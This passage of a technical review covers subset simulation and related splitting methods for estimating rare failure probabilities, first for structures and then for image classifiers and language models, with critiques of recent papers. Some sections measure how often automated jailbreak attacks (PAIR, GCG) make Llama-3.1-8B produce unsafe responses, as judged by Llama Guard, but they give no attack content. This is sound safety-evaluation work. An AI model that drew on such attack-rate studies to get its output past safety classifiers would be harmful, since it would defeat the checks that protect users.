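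### Moving a sample in a thousand dimensions

The Metropolis algorithm, the simplest kind of MCMC, changes all the inputs at once. In standard normal space it proposes v = u + sz, where u is the current sample, z is a list of independent standard normal numbers and s is the step size. It accepts v with probability min(1, φ(v)/φ(u)), where φ is the standard normal density, and otherwise stays at u.

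With 1,000 inputs and s = 1, the squared length of v is typically about 1,000 more than that of u. The ratio of densities is then around e^(−500), so the chain never moves. A smaller step raises the acceptance rate but makes the chain move slowly. *Bayesian Post-Processor and other Enhancements of Subset Simulation for Estimating Failure Probabilities* (Zuev, Beck and colleagues, 2011) cites a theoretical result that the best step size for n inputs is about 2.4/√n, which gives an acceptance rate near 23%. For 1,000 inputs the step is about 0.08, so an input needs roughly 170 accepted moves to drift by one unit, but a chain in subset simulation has only ten samples.

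Au and Beck's modified version treats each input separately. It proposes a new value near each uₖ and accepts it with probability min(1, φ(new)/φ(uₖ)), where φ is now the density of a single normal variable. With s = 1, about 70% of the inputs change, however many there are. The program then calculates g once for the assembled candidate. It keeps the candidate if g is below the current threshold and otherwise repeats the old sample. The rule for each input makes moves from a to b exactly as frequent as moves from b to a, which preserves the normal distribution. This works only if the inputs are independent, which is one reason for transforming them to standard normal space.

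*Estimation of Failure Probabilities via Local Subset Approximations* (Šehić and Karamehmedović, 2020) uses a later version that sets vₖ = ρuₖ + √(1 − ρ²)zₖ, with ρ between 0 and 1. If uₖ and zₖ are independent standard normal variables, vₖ is also standard normal, because ρ² + (1 − ρ²) = 1. The program can then skip the test on each input and check only g.

In either version, short steps produce nearly identical samples, while long steps lead to many rejections and therefore repeated samples. Zuev and colleagues advise adjusting the step until the chain accepts 30% to 50% of candidates. On two test problems with 1,000 inputs and a failure probability of 10⁻⁶, the best step sizes gave a coefficient of variation about a fifth smaller than s = 1 did.

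### How accurate the estimate is

Samples from one chain resemble each other, so they contain less information than independent samples. For level j, the squared coefficient of variation is

δⱼ² = (1 − pⱼ)/(Npⱼ) × (1 + γⱼ), with γⱼ = 2 Σ (1 − k/m) rⱼ(k), summed over k = 1, …, m − 1.

Here pⱼ is the conditional probability, m is the length of each chain and rⱼ(k) is the correlation between passing the next threshold now and passing it k steps later. If the samples are independent, γ is 0. If a chain of ten samples never moves, γ is 9 and the whole chain gives only as much information as one sample. When the errors at different levels are independent, the total is roughly δ² = δ₁² + … + δ_L².

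In the example with six levels, N = 1,000 and p₀ = 0.1, setting γ = 2 gives δ² ≈ 6 × 0.9/100 × 3 = 0.162, so δ is about 0.4. Plain Monte Carlo would need 1/(0.162 × 10⁻⁶), or about 6 million, samples for the same accuracy, while subset simulation needs 5,500. Bect and colleagues calculate that subset simulation would need 29,700 evaluations to reach δ = 0.1 if all samples were independent. With γ = 2 it would need about three times as many, still far fewer than the 10⁸ that plain Monte Carlo requires.

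A γ of 2 may be slightly optimistic. Zuev and colleagues ran the method 50 times on a problem with a flat boundary, 1,000 inputs, N = 1,000 and a failure probability of 10⁻³. They found δ = 0.28, which implies a γ of about 2.9. They also tested it on a six-storey steel frame in a simulated earthquake, where failure meant that one storey moved too far relative to the next. With the same N, δ was 0.20, whereas treating the samples as independent gave 0.13.

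The formula leaves out two other sources of error. Different chains can also be correlated, because their seeds may descend from the same earlier sample. Choosing the thresholds from the samples also introduces a bias, but it is proportional to 1/N and normally much smaller than the random error. Breitung (2017), in *The Geometry of Limit State Function Graphs and Subset Simulation*, raised a further problem with the usual confidence intervals. In 500 runs on one example, the estimates were strongly skewed, although their logarithms were close to normal. The limits of an interval should therefore be found by dividing and multiplying the estimate by the same factor. For δ = 0.4, a 95% interval runs from a little under half the estimate to a little over twice it.

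For a fixed total number of samples, δ² is proportional to (1 − p₀)/(p₀(ln p₀)²). This is smallest when p₀ is about 0.2, but anything from 0.1 to 0.3 is nearly as good. Bect and colleagues point out that larger values of p₀ are slightly better if seeds carried over to the next level aren't counted as new samples, as in the count of 5,500.

The most extreme version, a form of adaptive multilevel splitting, discards only the sample farthest from failure at each step, replaces it with a moved copy of another, and multiplies the estimate by 1 − 1/N. With ideal, independent replacements, δ² is about ln(1/p)/N. For p = 10⁻⁶ and N = 1,000, δ is 0.12 after about 14,800 evaluations, compared with 0.14 for ordinary subset simulation with the same number of independent samples.

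### When many samples share one score

The program uses g only to rank the samples, so replacing g with g³, which preserves the ranking, would make practically no difference. Creases and jumps in the boundary are not a problem in themselves either. But g must give some indication of how close a safe case is to failing.

Suppose g is 1 for every safe case and 0 for every failure. The first 1,000 samples probably all score 1, so they all meet the threshold and the next level is the same as the first. A program that still multiplies by 0.1 at each level would report smaller and smaller probabilities without getting closer to a failure. This problem arises with a judge that answers only yes or no, but not with an image classifier's margin.

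Scores with only a few distinct values cause less obvious errors. For example, a plant might have ten pumps, each independently out of order with probability 0.1. The plant fails if at least eight are out, so g = 8 − (number out), and the failure probability is 3.7 × 10⁻⁷. Of the first 1,000 samples, about 264 have at least two pumps out and about 70 have at least three, so no threshold passes exactly 100. The hundredth closest sample to failure has two pumps out, so the threshold is set at two. About 264 samples pass, but the standard formula still uses a factor of 0.1 instead of about 0.264.

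The threshold then rises to three, four and five pumps, with the same kind of error each time. By then the estimate is 10⁻⁴, while the true probability of five or more pumps being out is 1.6 × 10⁻³. The run usually stalls here because only about 90 of the 1,000 samples have a sixth pump out, so the hundredth closest to failure again has five out and the threshold does not move. Some programs keep only samples strictly beyond the threshold. In this example they would keep 70 samples at the first level instead of 264, and the recorded factor of 0.1 would be too large.

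To fix this, the program multiplies by the fraction of samples that actually pass and moves a stalled threshold to the next possible value. Every step from two pumps to eight has a conditional probability of at least 4%, so 1,000 samples per level are enough for a rough estimate. If the score instead had a single jump with a probability of 10⁻⁵, the program would have to find it by something close to plain sampling.

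### When the levels lead the wrong way

A chain of ten samples does not move far from its seed. If the cases below a threshold form separate regions, a chain that starts in one region rarely reaches another, so each region needs its own seeds. Subset simulation uses the samples closest to failure at each stage as seeds, but Breitung showed that these samples may be a poor guide to where most failures are.

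The best-known counterexample has two standard normal inputs and g = min(g₁, g₂), where

- g₁ = 0.85 − 0.1u₁ up to u₁ = 3.5, and 4 − u₁ beyond it
- g₂ = 2.3 − u₂ up to u₂ = 2, and 0.5 − 0.1u₂ beyond it.

The system fails if u₁ ≥ 4 or u₂ ≥ 5. The failure probability is 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, and the first condition accounts for 99% of it. But g₁ falls slowly at first and then quickly, while g₂ falls quickly at first and then slowly. The table gives the regions that perfect sampling would produce.

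| Probability of the region | Needed on the u₁ side | Needed on the u₂ side | Share of probability on the u₁ side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹ | u₁ ≥ 1.65 | u₂ ≥ 1.62 | 49% |
| 10⁻² | u₁ ≥ 3.73 | u₂ ≥ 2.33 | 1% |
| 10⁻³ | u₁ ≥ 3.81 | u₂ ≥ 3.11 | 7% |
| 10⁻⁴ | u₁ ≥ 3.89 | u₂ ≥ 3.89 | 50% |
| 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ (failure) | u₁ ≥ 4 | u₂ ≥ 5 | 99% |

At the second level, N = 500 gives 50 seeds, of which an average of only 0.5 come from the side with nearly all the failures. If none come from that side, the samples move toward u₂ = 5 and the estimate ends up near 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, about 110 times too low. If one does, it represents 2% of the level instead of 1%, and the final estimate tends to be too high.

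Kinnear and DiazDelaO (2022) ran this example 100 times with N = 500 in *Branching Subset Simulation*. The samples missed the main failure region in 77 runs. The 100 estimates averaged 2.4 × 10⁻⁵, fairly close to the true value, but hardly any single estimate was close. The 23 runs that found the region must have averaged about three times the true value. When a run misses the region, its δ doesn't reveal the miss, because δ is computed only from the places the chains visited. Repeating the run helps, but at this rate ten runs would still all miss the region about 7% of the time.

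Breitung also showed that the result can depend on how the engineer writes g, even if the failures stay the same. In one example, a system fails if u₁ ≥ 5 or u₂ ≤ −4. With g = min(5 − u₁, 4 + u₂), subset simulation gives about 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, which is correct. Breitung replaced 4 + u₂ with an S-shaped curve that crosses zero at the same place, and reported an estimate of 2.9 × 10⁻⁷. The formula in the preprint may contain a slip, because the curve as written should guide the samples correctly. It never rises above 0.5, so it is the smaller term unless u₁ exceeds about 4.5.

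But the effect is real, and a change of units is enough to cause it. Suppose the engineer writes the second term as 10(4 + u₂), as if one margin were in centimetres and the other in millimetres. The closest 10% of samples then have u₁ ≥ 1.28 or u₂ ≤ −3.63. Only one sample in 7,000 meets the second condition, so about 87% of runs with N = 1,000 start with no seed near the more likely kind of failure. FORM uses the distance to the design point, which is the same in either unit.

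Adding samples would eventually solve both of these problems, but another of Breitung's examples is harder. In that example, g is about 8 at the origin, rises to 26 two units to the left, and falls to zero 4.3 units to the left, at the nearest failure. Any sample that starts to move towards that failure looks safer than the rest, so the program discards it.

A fourth example has four equally likely failure regions, arranged symmetrically. Of Breitung's 50 runs, nine found all four regions and 29 found three. Breitung warns that missing regions may make the estimate too low, but the symmetry makes that doubtful. If one of four identical regions loses its samples, the same fraction of samples passes the next threshold in the other three, so the product of the fractions is still about right. Losing a region still matters to an engineer who wants to know every way the system can fail, and it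 affects the probability estimate when the regions differ, as they do in the table.

Au and Wang, in a textbook on the method, suggest plotting the estimated probability against the threshold and looking for sudden bends. Breitung replies that such a curve can't reveal the geometry behind most of these failures, and recommends subset simulation only where some other method can check the answer. That condition seems too strict for problems with a thousand inputs, where FORM may be no more reliable. Still, a few searches for design points from different starting positions take little compute if gradients are available, and they may find a region that subset simulation missed, even when FORM's probability estimate is poor.

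### Repairs for several failure regions

Most repairs try to keep the seeds from all ending up in one region. Kinnear and DiazDelaO's branching method calculates g at the midpoint between pairs of samples. If the midpoint is farther from failure than both samples, the samples probably belong to different regions. In Breitung's first example, g is 0.65 at (2, 0) and 0.3 at (0, 2), but 0.75 at their midpoint (1, 1), so the test separates them. The method uses many of these tests to divide the input space, runs subset simulation in each part with its own thresholds, and adds up the probabilities.

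They report that branching is less likely than the original method to miss regions. But their tests had only two inputs, and they acknowledge that dividing the space gets harder as inputs are added. The midpoints also require extra evaluations, 190 for every 20 samples compared.

Kinnear and DiazDelaO (2026), in *Niching Importance Sampling for Multi-modal Rare-event Simulation*, use the same midpoint test differently. They run one chain at a time and bar each new chain from regions that earlier chains have explored. They then use the failures found this way as starting points for importance sampling. They report that, on several difficult examples, this consistently avoided the split between very low and very high estimates.

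A third approach fits a fast approximation to g and refines it where it is uncertain. In *Rare event estimation using stochastic spectral embedding* (2021), most runs on Breitung's first example also began by underestimating the failure probability, but the method later found the region it had missed. Šehić and Karamehmedović used an approximation to cut the number of evaluations by more than 80% on standard test problems, but unlike ordinary subset simulation, their method needs a smooth g.

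*Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (Helal and Elvira, 2025) replaces the Markov chains with several proposal distributions. Each proposal contributes its own best samples to the next level, so samples from one failure region can't easily displace those from the others. On a system with four failure regions and a failure probability of 6.4 × 10⁻⁵, four proposals with 200 samples each per level gave a typical error of 4.5%. With two proposals the error was 34%, so a tester needs a rough idea of how many regions there are.

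They compared their method with a variant of subset simulation that draws from a single proposal, and the variant was inaccurate with many inputs. On a flat boundary with 80 inputs, it estimated a probability of 5.6 × 10⁻¹² when the true value was 2.3 × 10⁻⁴, while their method gave 2.1 × 10⁻⁴. This is little evidence against Au and Beck's original, which uses Markov chains and which Zuev found accurate on a flat boundary with 1,000 inputs.

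## Subset simulation and related splitting methods on neural networks

Subset simulation depends on a number that measures how close a safe case is to failing. For a structure, that number comes from the physics. For a neural network, it may come from the network's own outputs, a measurement of its answer, or a second model trained to tell good cases from bad ones. Choosing among these is easy for image classifiers but hard for language models.

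### Image classifiers and the logit margin

Logits are the scores that a classifier gives to the possible labels, so the margin that serves as its g is called the logit margin. This margin has nearly everything a splitting method needs, because every picture has one, it changes gradually as the pixels change, and two different pictures almost never share the same value.

In *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018), Webb, Rainforth and colleagues were the first to apply splitting to the failure probability of neural networks. Their version uses much longer chains than Au and Beck's. At each threshold it draws N copies at random from the samples that pass, moves every copy M times by MCMC and keeps only the final positions. This makes the samples less dependent on each other, but each level takes N × M network evaluations instead of about N.

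Their main test used a small network with six inputs that predicts whether two cars will collide. It comes with 500 properties, each of which restricts the network's answer over some range of inputs. Formal verification, which proves whether any input violates a property, had already shown that violations exist for exactly 172 of them. Webb and colleagues drew inputs uniformly from each property's range and set N = 10,000, M = 1,000 and p₀ = 0.1. Splitting found violations of all 172 properties, while plain Monte Carlo with 10¹⁰ samples missed 8 of them. Both methods returned zero for the other 328. A typical splitting run took about 3 seconds and a plain Monte Carlo run about 3 minutes.

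With these settings, each level after the first takes ten million evaluations, so the advantage over plain Monte Carlo depends on how rare the failure is. For p = 10⁻⁶, the method needs about 50 million evaluations and has a coefficient of variation of about 7% if the final positions are nearly independent. Plain Monte Carlo needs about 185 million for the same accuracy, less than four times as many. For p = 10⁻¹⁰, the method needs 90 million evaluations, and plain Monte Carlo needs about 10¹² for the same accuracy. Much of the splitting computation was also avoidable, because M = 100 gave nearly the same estimates on these properties.

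Webb and colleagues also tested the method on images, adding uniform noise to one MNIST or CIFAR-10 image at a time. The splitting estimates matched plain Monte Carlo wherever failures were common enough for simple sampling to find them. The larger CIFAR-10 images needed longer chains. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 kinds of object, they tested a network with about two million parameters. Memory limited them to 300 samples per level, but the estimates still agreed with plain Monte Carlo. This comparison is not possible for the smallest probabilities, and the evidence for those is that the curve of estimates continues smoothly as the noise shrinks.

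### A failure probability that may be zero

Unlike a bridge, which an engineer can assume will fail under some load, a classifier may make no mistakes within a small range of noise. The thresholds then keep approaching g = 0 and the program never ends. Webb and colleagues therefore choose a probability P_min that is too small to matter. The running estimate is a product of fractions, so it can only fall, and the program stops and reports zero once it drops below P_min. In one experiment they set P_min to e⁻²⁵⁰, or about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰⁹, which takes 109 levels to reach.

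A positive estimate proves that failures exist, because the run has found failing inputs. A reported zero is weaker evidence that there are none. The chains may have moved away from the failures, as in Breitung's examples, or the failures may be rarer than P_min, and failures that rare still matter if someone is looking for them.

Even so, the zeros are useful in combination with proofs. Webb and colleagues tested 50 MNIST pictures on a network while it was being trained to resist noise. A separate method can prove that some pictures have no errors within a given range of changes, so the share it certifies is a lower bound on the share that is truly safe. The share for which splitting returns zero is an upper bound, because a safe picture always produces a zero. The training prepared the network for changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. For changes of up to 0.3, the failure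 probabilities began to rise after about 20 passes through the training data.

*Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness* (Tit, Furon and Rousset, 2021) uses a hypothesis test to decide when to stop. It applies the extreme form of splitting, which replaces only the sample farthest from failure at each step. With ideal replacements, the number of steps before all N samples are failures follows a Poisson distribution with mean N ln(1/p). For N = 100 and p = 10⁻⁶, the mean is 1,382, and only about 5% of runs take more than 1,443 steps. If some samples are still safe after 1,443 steps, the tester can reject the hypothesis that p is 10⁻⁶ or more, with a 5% risk of error. Even with 100 MCMC moves per step, this takes about 144,000 evaluations, compared with the three million failure-free trials that the rule of three requires. The 5% risk holds only if the replacements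 are close to independent, and a chain stuck in the wrong region can violate that condition without warning.

*Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation* (2023), a later paper by the same three researchers, uses the classifier's gradients. The gradient of the margin shows which small pixel changes bring a picture closer to failure, so the chain does not have to find them by random trial and error.

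### Why a verdict on text gives no levels

Most of the failures that worry language model developers are identified by a judge's yes-or-no verdict, such as whether a response contains working instructions for a weapon. These failures have no margin, which leads to the stall described in the previous section.

Asking the judge for a rating from 1 to 10 is of limited help because nearly all ordinary responses would get a 1, so they would still be tied at the first threshold. A refusal also reads much the same whether the model almost complied or never came close, so a judge that sees only the text can't tell these cases apart.

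Subset simulation also needs to make small changes to a sample, and a prompt made of tokens has no obvious small changes. Several papers from 2026 address both problems, and they differ in what they sample and how they score it.

### Failures that come with a measurement

Some undesirable behaviour is a matter of degree. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) studied responses that are too long or repeat themselves, both of which waste computation. For length, they defined g = 20,000 − (number of tokens in the response), so a response of 20,000 tokens or more is a failure, and one of 5,000 is closer to failure than one of 500.

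Each prompt starts as 200 independent standard normal variables. A fixed linear map turns these into 40 points in the embedding space of a small language model, and the program replaces each point with the nearest token. The 40 tokens form the prompt, and a small change in the 200 variables usually changes only some of them. Au and Beck's original algorithm can then run without modification. The model under test may be different from the small model, and the tester may be able to reach it only through its public interface.

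For ten models with public weights, the researchers always took the most probable next token, so only the prompt was random. With the same prompt distribution for all ten, the probability of an over-long response ranged from 1.3 × 10⁻³ to 1, the value for Phi-4-reasoning. The researchers also tested two proprietary models with sampled responses, so both the prompt and the response were random. The estimates were 1.3 × 10⁻² for GPT-5.4 at its "xhigh" reasoning setting and 3.4 × 10⁻⁴ for Claude Sonnet 4.6 at its "high" setting.

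Most of these failures are too common to need splitting. The run on GPT-5.4 took 1,900 evaluations, and the same number of plain samples would have contained about 25 failures. The Claude estimate is more interesting, because 3,700 plain samples would have contained only one or two failures. But the favourable comparisons with plain Monte Carlo covered four tests on open models and did not include the Claude estimate. The program also uses the standard factor of 0.1 even when several responses tie at the threshold, an error that Eshra and colleagues acknowledge and leave for later work.

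The prompts are strings of tokens that nobody would type, and the estimated probabilities depend on which small model supplies the embeddings. Switching to a different one changed the estimate for one tested model by a factor of 59. Eshra and colleagues therefore present their probabilities as a way to compare models under fixed conditions, and warn against reading them as failure rates in ordinary use. Their approach also leaves out the most serious failures, because there is no natural measure of how close a harmless answer is to a dangerous one.

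### A score learned from hidden representations

In *SCARCE*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) propose learning the missing score from examples. A neural network called an encoder turns each case into a list of numbers. The tester collects these lists for some labelled failures and some normal cases, then chooses a formula, which they call a ruler, that gives higher values near the failures. One simple ruler measures how far a new case lies along the line from the centre of the normal cases to the centre of the failures. Subset simulation then uses the ruler as its failure score.

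The first test used MNIST images with random changes to the input. Plain Monte Carlo with a million samples per image gave an average failure probability of 4.03 × 10⁻³ over 100 images. The five best rulers gave averages between 4.02 × 10⁻³ and 4.03 × 10⁻³, while standard subset simulation gave 9.64 × 10⁻³. The standard method's average error on individual images was roughly 400 to 500 times larger than with those five rulers.

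That ratio depends on a weak baseline. Wang and colleagues attribute the standard method's errors to a threshold set too loosely, and Webb and colleagues had already closely matched plain Monte Carlo on MNIST using the logit margin. The comparison is therefore poor evidence that a learned score beats the margin. A failure probability of 1 in 250 is also common enough for plain Monte Carlo to measure to within 10% with about 25,000 samples, whereas the learned scores used between 660,000 and 715,000 evaluations per image.

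For language models, they tested how often an automated attack called PAIR makes Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct produce an unsafe response. A response counted as a failure if Llama Guard, a model trained to label unsafe text, gave "unsafe" a probability above 0.8. They computed the score from Llama Guard's hidden state, the 4,096 numbers inside the model after it has read a response. The best version of the score compressed these numbers and measured each response along the direction in which the compressed states varied most.

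A high score and a real failure are different events, so the method needs a correction. Let A be the event that the score exceeds a chosen threshold. Precision is the share of cases in A that are failures, and recall is the share of failures that are in A. The probability that a case is both in A and a failure equals P(A) × precision, and it also equals P(failure) × recall. Therefore

P(failure) = P(A) × precision / recall.

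If 10% of responses score above the threshold, 60% of those responses are failures, and 75% of all failures score above the threshold, then the failure probability is 0.10 × 0.60/0.75 = 8%.

With this correction, the estimates differed from the reference values by 2.6% on average. The reference values are counts from a limited number of attacks, with uncertainty intervals that extend 27.9% to either side, and Wang and colleagues interpret the result as agreement within that uncertainty. But the agreement is closer than independent estimates should produce. If those are 95% intervals, the reference values typically differ from the true values by about 11%, so even a perfect method would usually differ from the reference values by about that much. The estimates seem to share the reference values' random errors, most likely because both come from the same labelled responses. A tester with enough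 labelled responses to measure precision and recall can also count the failures directly.

The events are also less rare than they appear, because the attacks succeeded 5% to 25% of the time. Wang and colleagues got small probabilities by multiplying these rates by η, an assumed share of users who are attackers. With η = 0.001, an attack success rate of 10% becomes a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ over all users. But a tester who assumes η can measure the 10% to within a tenth of its value with 900 attacks, then multiply by η. The failure probability for ordinary users is the difficult one to estimate, and their calculation treats it as negligible. If ordinary users' prompts led to failure with a probability of 10⁻⁴, they would cause about as many failures as the attackers.

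Wang and colleagues also prove a bound that holds at every level of a run, even if the tester stops early. If each level's estimated fraction is not too high on average, the chance that the estimate ever reaches 1/δ times the true probability is at most δ. With δ = 0.05, this means 95% confidence that the estimate is less than 20 times the true probability. After an estimate of 10⁻⁶, the bound implies that the true probability is above 5 × 10⁻⁸ but sets no upper limit, although the paper's appendix describes the reported probability as "a statistically valid upper bound". The bound therefore does not rule out underestimation, which is the most important error for safety. A run that misses the main failure region, as most did in Kinnear and DiazDelaO's tests, satisfies the bound even if its estimate is 100 times too low.

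The learned scores did not transfer reliably either. The most accurate ruler on MNIST had an average error of about 4,000% on the language model. The best language model ruler did better on a different style of attack, GCG, but only after the researchers measured precision and recall again on the new attacks. With the old values, the estimate was 0.58 times the target. Each new kind of attack therefore needs its own labelled examples, and a tester may not have any for the attack that matters.

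### Splitting in activation space

When the failure is a single token, a language model's score can be a margin, calculated as the unwanted token's logit minus the highest logit among the other tokens at that position. Moving through text in small steps is still a problem. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, avoid it by sampling the model's internal activations instead of its inputs. They call the method gradient activation adaptive multilevel splitting (GA-AMLS).

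The method first runs the model on ordinary samples from the input distribution and records the activations just before the logits, which are lists of 512 numbers in the paper's models. It rescales and rotates these lists so that the coordinates are uncorrelated, with mean 0 and variance 1. It then fits a Student-t distribution to the coordinates and treats them as independent. After that, the sampler draws activations from the fitted distribution and uses no more text.

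A Student-t distribution looks like a normal one near the middle but has heavier tails, and real activations contain large outliers. A Student-t variable with five degrees of freedom is more than six standard deviations above its mean about once in 3,500 draws, compared with about once in a billion for a normal variable. In Parulekar and Liu's tuning experiments, switching to a normal distribution raised the error measure about fivefold in the median case.

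To move a sample u, the program proposes

u′ = u + h ∇log π(u) + √(2h) ξ,

where π is the fitted density, h is a step size and ξ is a list of independent standard normal numbers. It rejects u′ if its score is below the current threshold and otherwise applies the usual MCMC acceptance test. The gradient belongs to the fitted density, so it pulls samples back towards typical activations, and only the thresholds push them towards failure. Tit, Furon and Rousset used gradients the other way, to find failures faster.

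Parulekar and Liu tested GA-AMLS on a benchmark by Wu and Hilton (2025). The task is to estimate the probability that a model, given random inputs and always picking its most probable token, outputs a particular target token. The targets had probabilities from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁵, and the reference values came from 2³² (about 4.3 billion) samples for each input distribution. Estimators based on importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens. The best of the other methods, an activation-based estimator called quadratic logit decomposition (QLD), avoided zeros but usually overestimated the probability. GA-AMLS was closer to the right value on average, but its errors varied more from token to token.

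Which of the two is better depends on the cost of different errors. Squared error is useless here, since an estimate of 10⁻⁶ for a true value of 10⁻⁹ would hardly register. Parulekar and Liu measure the loss for an estimate p of a true probability q as

q^(α−2) ∫ (t − q)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, integrated from q to p.

The factor in front makes the loss depend almost entirely on the ratio p/q, so an error of a factor of ten gives about the same loss at 10⁻⁵ as at 10⁻⁹. The small constant ε keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero. The exponent α sets how heavily the loss penalizes underestimates relative to overestimates. If ε is ignored and r = p/q, the loss for α = 1.5 is 2√r + 2/√r − 4, which is the same for an estimate ten times too high as for one ten times too low. For α = 2 the loss is ln r + 1/r − 1, which is nearly five times as large for an estimate ten times too low as for one ten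 times too high.

Two invented estimators show how this can reverse a ranking.

| Estimator | Average loss, α = 1.5 | Average loss, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Half the estimates 5 times too high, half 5 times too low | 1.37 | 1.60 |
| Every estimate 8 times too high | 2.36 | 1.20 |

The real comparison followed the same pattern. With α = 1.5, GA-AMLS beat QLD on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with it on the two-layer model. With α = 2, QLD won because it seldom underestimated, which is the error penalized more heavily. A safety team might well prefer QLD's high estimates, but its lead comes from an unintended bias that may differ on other models. Starting with the more accurate estimator and adding a deliberate margin would be safer.

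The reference values are also imprecise for the smallest probabilities. An event with probability 10⁻⁹ occurs about four times in 2³² samples, which gives a relative error of nearly 50%. Parulekar and Liu found that the scatter of the estimators was considerably larger than this, so noise in the reference values does not explain the main results.

A more basic limit is that GA-AMLS estimates a probability under the fitted distribution, which need not equal the probability over real text. The activations it finds may correspond to no possible input. Even if the program samples the tail of the Student-t distribution perfectly, the shape of that tail is an assumption, and the estimate can depend heavily on it, as the figures of one in 3,500 and one in a billion show. Parulekar and Liu traced some of their worst underestimates to the mismatch between the fitted distribution and the true one.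 Their models had at most four layers, the inputs were independent random tokens and each failure was a single token, so the experiments were much simpler than a conversation with a modern assistant.

### Copying and dropping partly written responses

If the prompt is fixed and only the response is random, a language model is more like Kahn and Harris's particles than like a bridge, because it generates the response one token at a time. Two copies of a half-written response soon diverge, so MCMC isn't needed to make them differ. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) use this property in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, which applies a method physicists have used to study molecular motion since the 1990s.

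The program writes N responses in parallel and gives each a weight of 1/N. At regular checkpoints it pauses, sorts the partial responses into groups and resamples them so that each group has about the same number. Suppose there are eight partial responses with a weight of 1/8 each. Six look harmless and two seem more likely to end in failure. The harmless group has a total weight of 6/8 and the risky group 2/8. The program draws four responses from each group, with replacement and in proportion to their weights, and splits the group's total weight equally among them. Each harmless response then has a weight of 3/16 and each risky one 1/16, so the weights still add up to 1. All eight continue to the next checkpoint. When the responses are complete, the estimated failure probability is the total weight of those that failed.

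Promising responses therefore get more attempts, and each attempt counts for less. To see that the two effects cancel exactly, let h(x) be the chance that a partial response x ends in failure. Before the redistribution, response i with weight wᵢ adds wᵢh(xᵢ) to the expected estimate. Suppose its group has a total weight W and receives n draws. Each draw picks response i with probability wᵢ/W and gives it a weight of W/n, so the expected contribution of response i afterwards is

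n × (wᵢ/W) × (W/n) × h(xᵢ) = wᵢh(xᵢ),

the same as before. The argument never uses how the groups were formed, and the program doesn't need to know h. Even random groups give an unbiased estimate. Subset simulation has no comparable protection, since a misleading score can make nearly every run too low.

An unbiased estimate can still be very noisy, and the groups determine how noisy. Ideally, each group would contain responses with similar values of h. A toxicity classifier gives little information from the first few words of a story, so Liu and colleagues use a standard clustering algorithm to group early partial responses by the language model's hidden states, then switch to the classifier's score later. They tested this on a small model that writes children's stories, with one fixed prompt and a failure probability of about 1.2 × 10⁻⁵. Each run used 14,336 responses. The last column gives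 the number of plain samples needed to match the accuracy of one sample from the method.

| How the program grouped partial responses | Average estimate | Standard deviation between runs | Gain over plain Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden states averaged over all tokens, then toxicity score | 1.29 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.00 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.16 |
| Last token's hidden states from two layers, then toxicity score | 1.25 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.07 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.02 |
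| Last token's hidden state from one layer, then toxicity score | 1.19 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.93 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.01 |
| Toxicity score throughout | 1.86 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.79 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.38 |
| Random groups | 2.14 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.00 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.18 |

At best, the method halves the number of samples needed. It does worse than plain Monte Carlo when the groups are poor, because a response that fails after accumulating a large weight adds a lot to the estimate at once. Even in the top row, the standard deviation of a single run is about 1.6 times the true probability, so one run gives an unreliable estimate. Liu and colleagues also report that the average estimate in the second row is within 1% of the reference value, but that agreement is mostly luck, because the reference value comes from about 13 failures in a million samples and has an error of about 28%.

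They also tested Llama-3.1-8B on harmful requests, with 1,024 responses per run. The method that combines hidden states with the judge's score gave estimates 14% to 26% away from the reference values in the three categories reported in the main text. Using the score alone gave errors of 32% to 61%. These failures had probabilities between 0.25% and 3.8%, which plain Monte Carlo can estimate. In the two more common categories, the estimates varied between runs at least as much as plain Monte Carlo estimates would with the same number of responses. In the rarest category, they varied less than half as much, though this figure is based on only five runs.

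A more distinctive advantage is that the method's responses can be reused when the definition of failure changes. Liu and colleagues ran the method for one toxicity threshold, then lowered the threshold and estimated the new, larger probability from the same responses, with errors between about 1% and 14%. Two methods that steer the model towards the original kind of failure were off by about 60% at the lowest threshold, because they had produced too few of the milder responses that now counted as failures. Developers often revise their definitions of harm, so reusable samples could be more useful than a twofold gain in efficiency.

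### Learning where a response is heading

Weighted Ensemble needs only a rough guess at which partial responses are likely to fail, while other methods are designed to learn h itself. In *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024), Zhao, Brekelmans, Makhzani and Grosse train a "twist function" to predict the expected final score from a partial response. If the final score is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the ideal twist function is h.

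Sequential Monte Carlo methods move a set of weighted samples through a series of distributions, dropping some samples and copying others. Subset simulation defines these distributions with a series of thresholds, whereas twisted sequential Monte Carlo moves forward one token at a time. At each token, it targets the distribution that partial responses would have if only those ending in failure were kept. A perfect twist function would make every response end in failure, and the weights would give the exact failure probability. If the twist function is poor, the method drops responses that would have failed later, and the few that survive by chance get large weights.

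The function is hard to train when failures are rare, because plain samples contain almost none to learn from. Intermediate thresholds can help, since a moderately toxic story is much easier to find than an extremely toxic one. *Adaptive Multilevel Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo for Rare Events Estimation in Language Models* (2026), by four of the five researchers behind Weighted Ensemble, combines twisted sampling with adaptive levels. Liu and colleagues class this method with those that construct a proposal distribution, so it has the same weakness if the definition of failure changes.

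Their main comparisons use the original twisted method and leave out the multilevel one. In the story test, the original method's estimates had a standard deviation of 4.31 × 10⁻⁵ between runs. The formula behind the table converts this to a gain of about 0.47, so plain Monte Carlo would have been about twice as efficient, even without counting the computation needed to train the twist function.

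## Importance sampling, which samples where failures are likely and reweights

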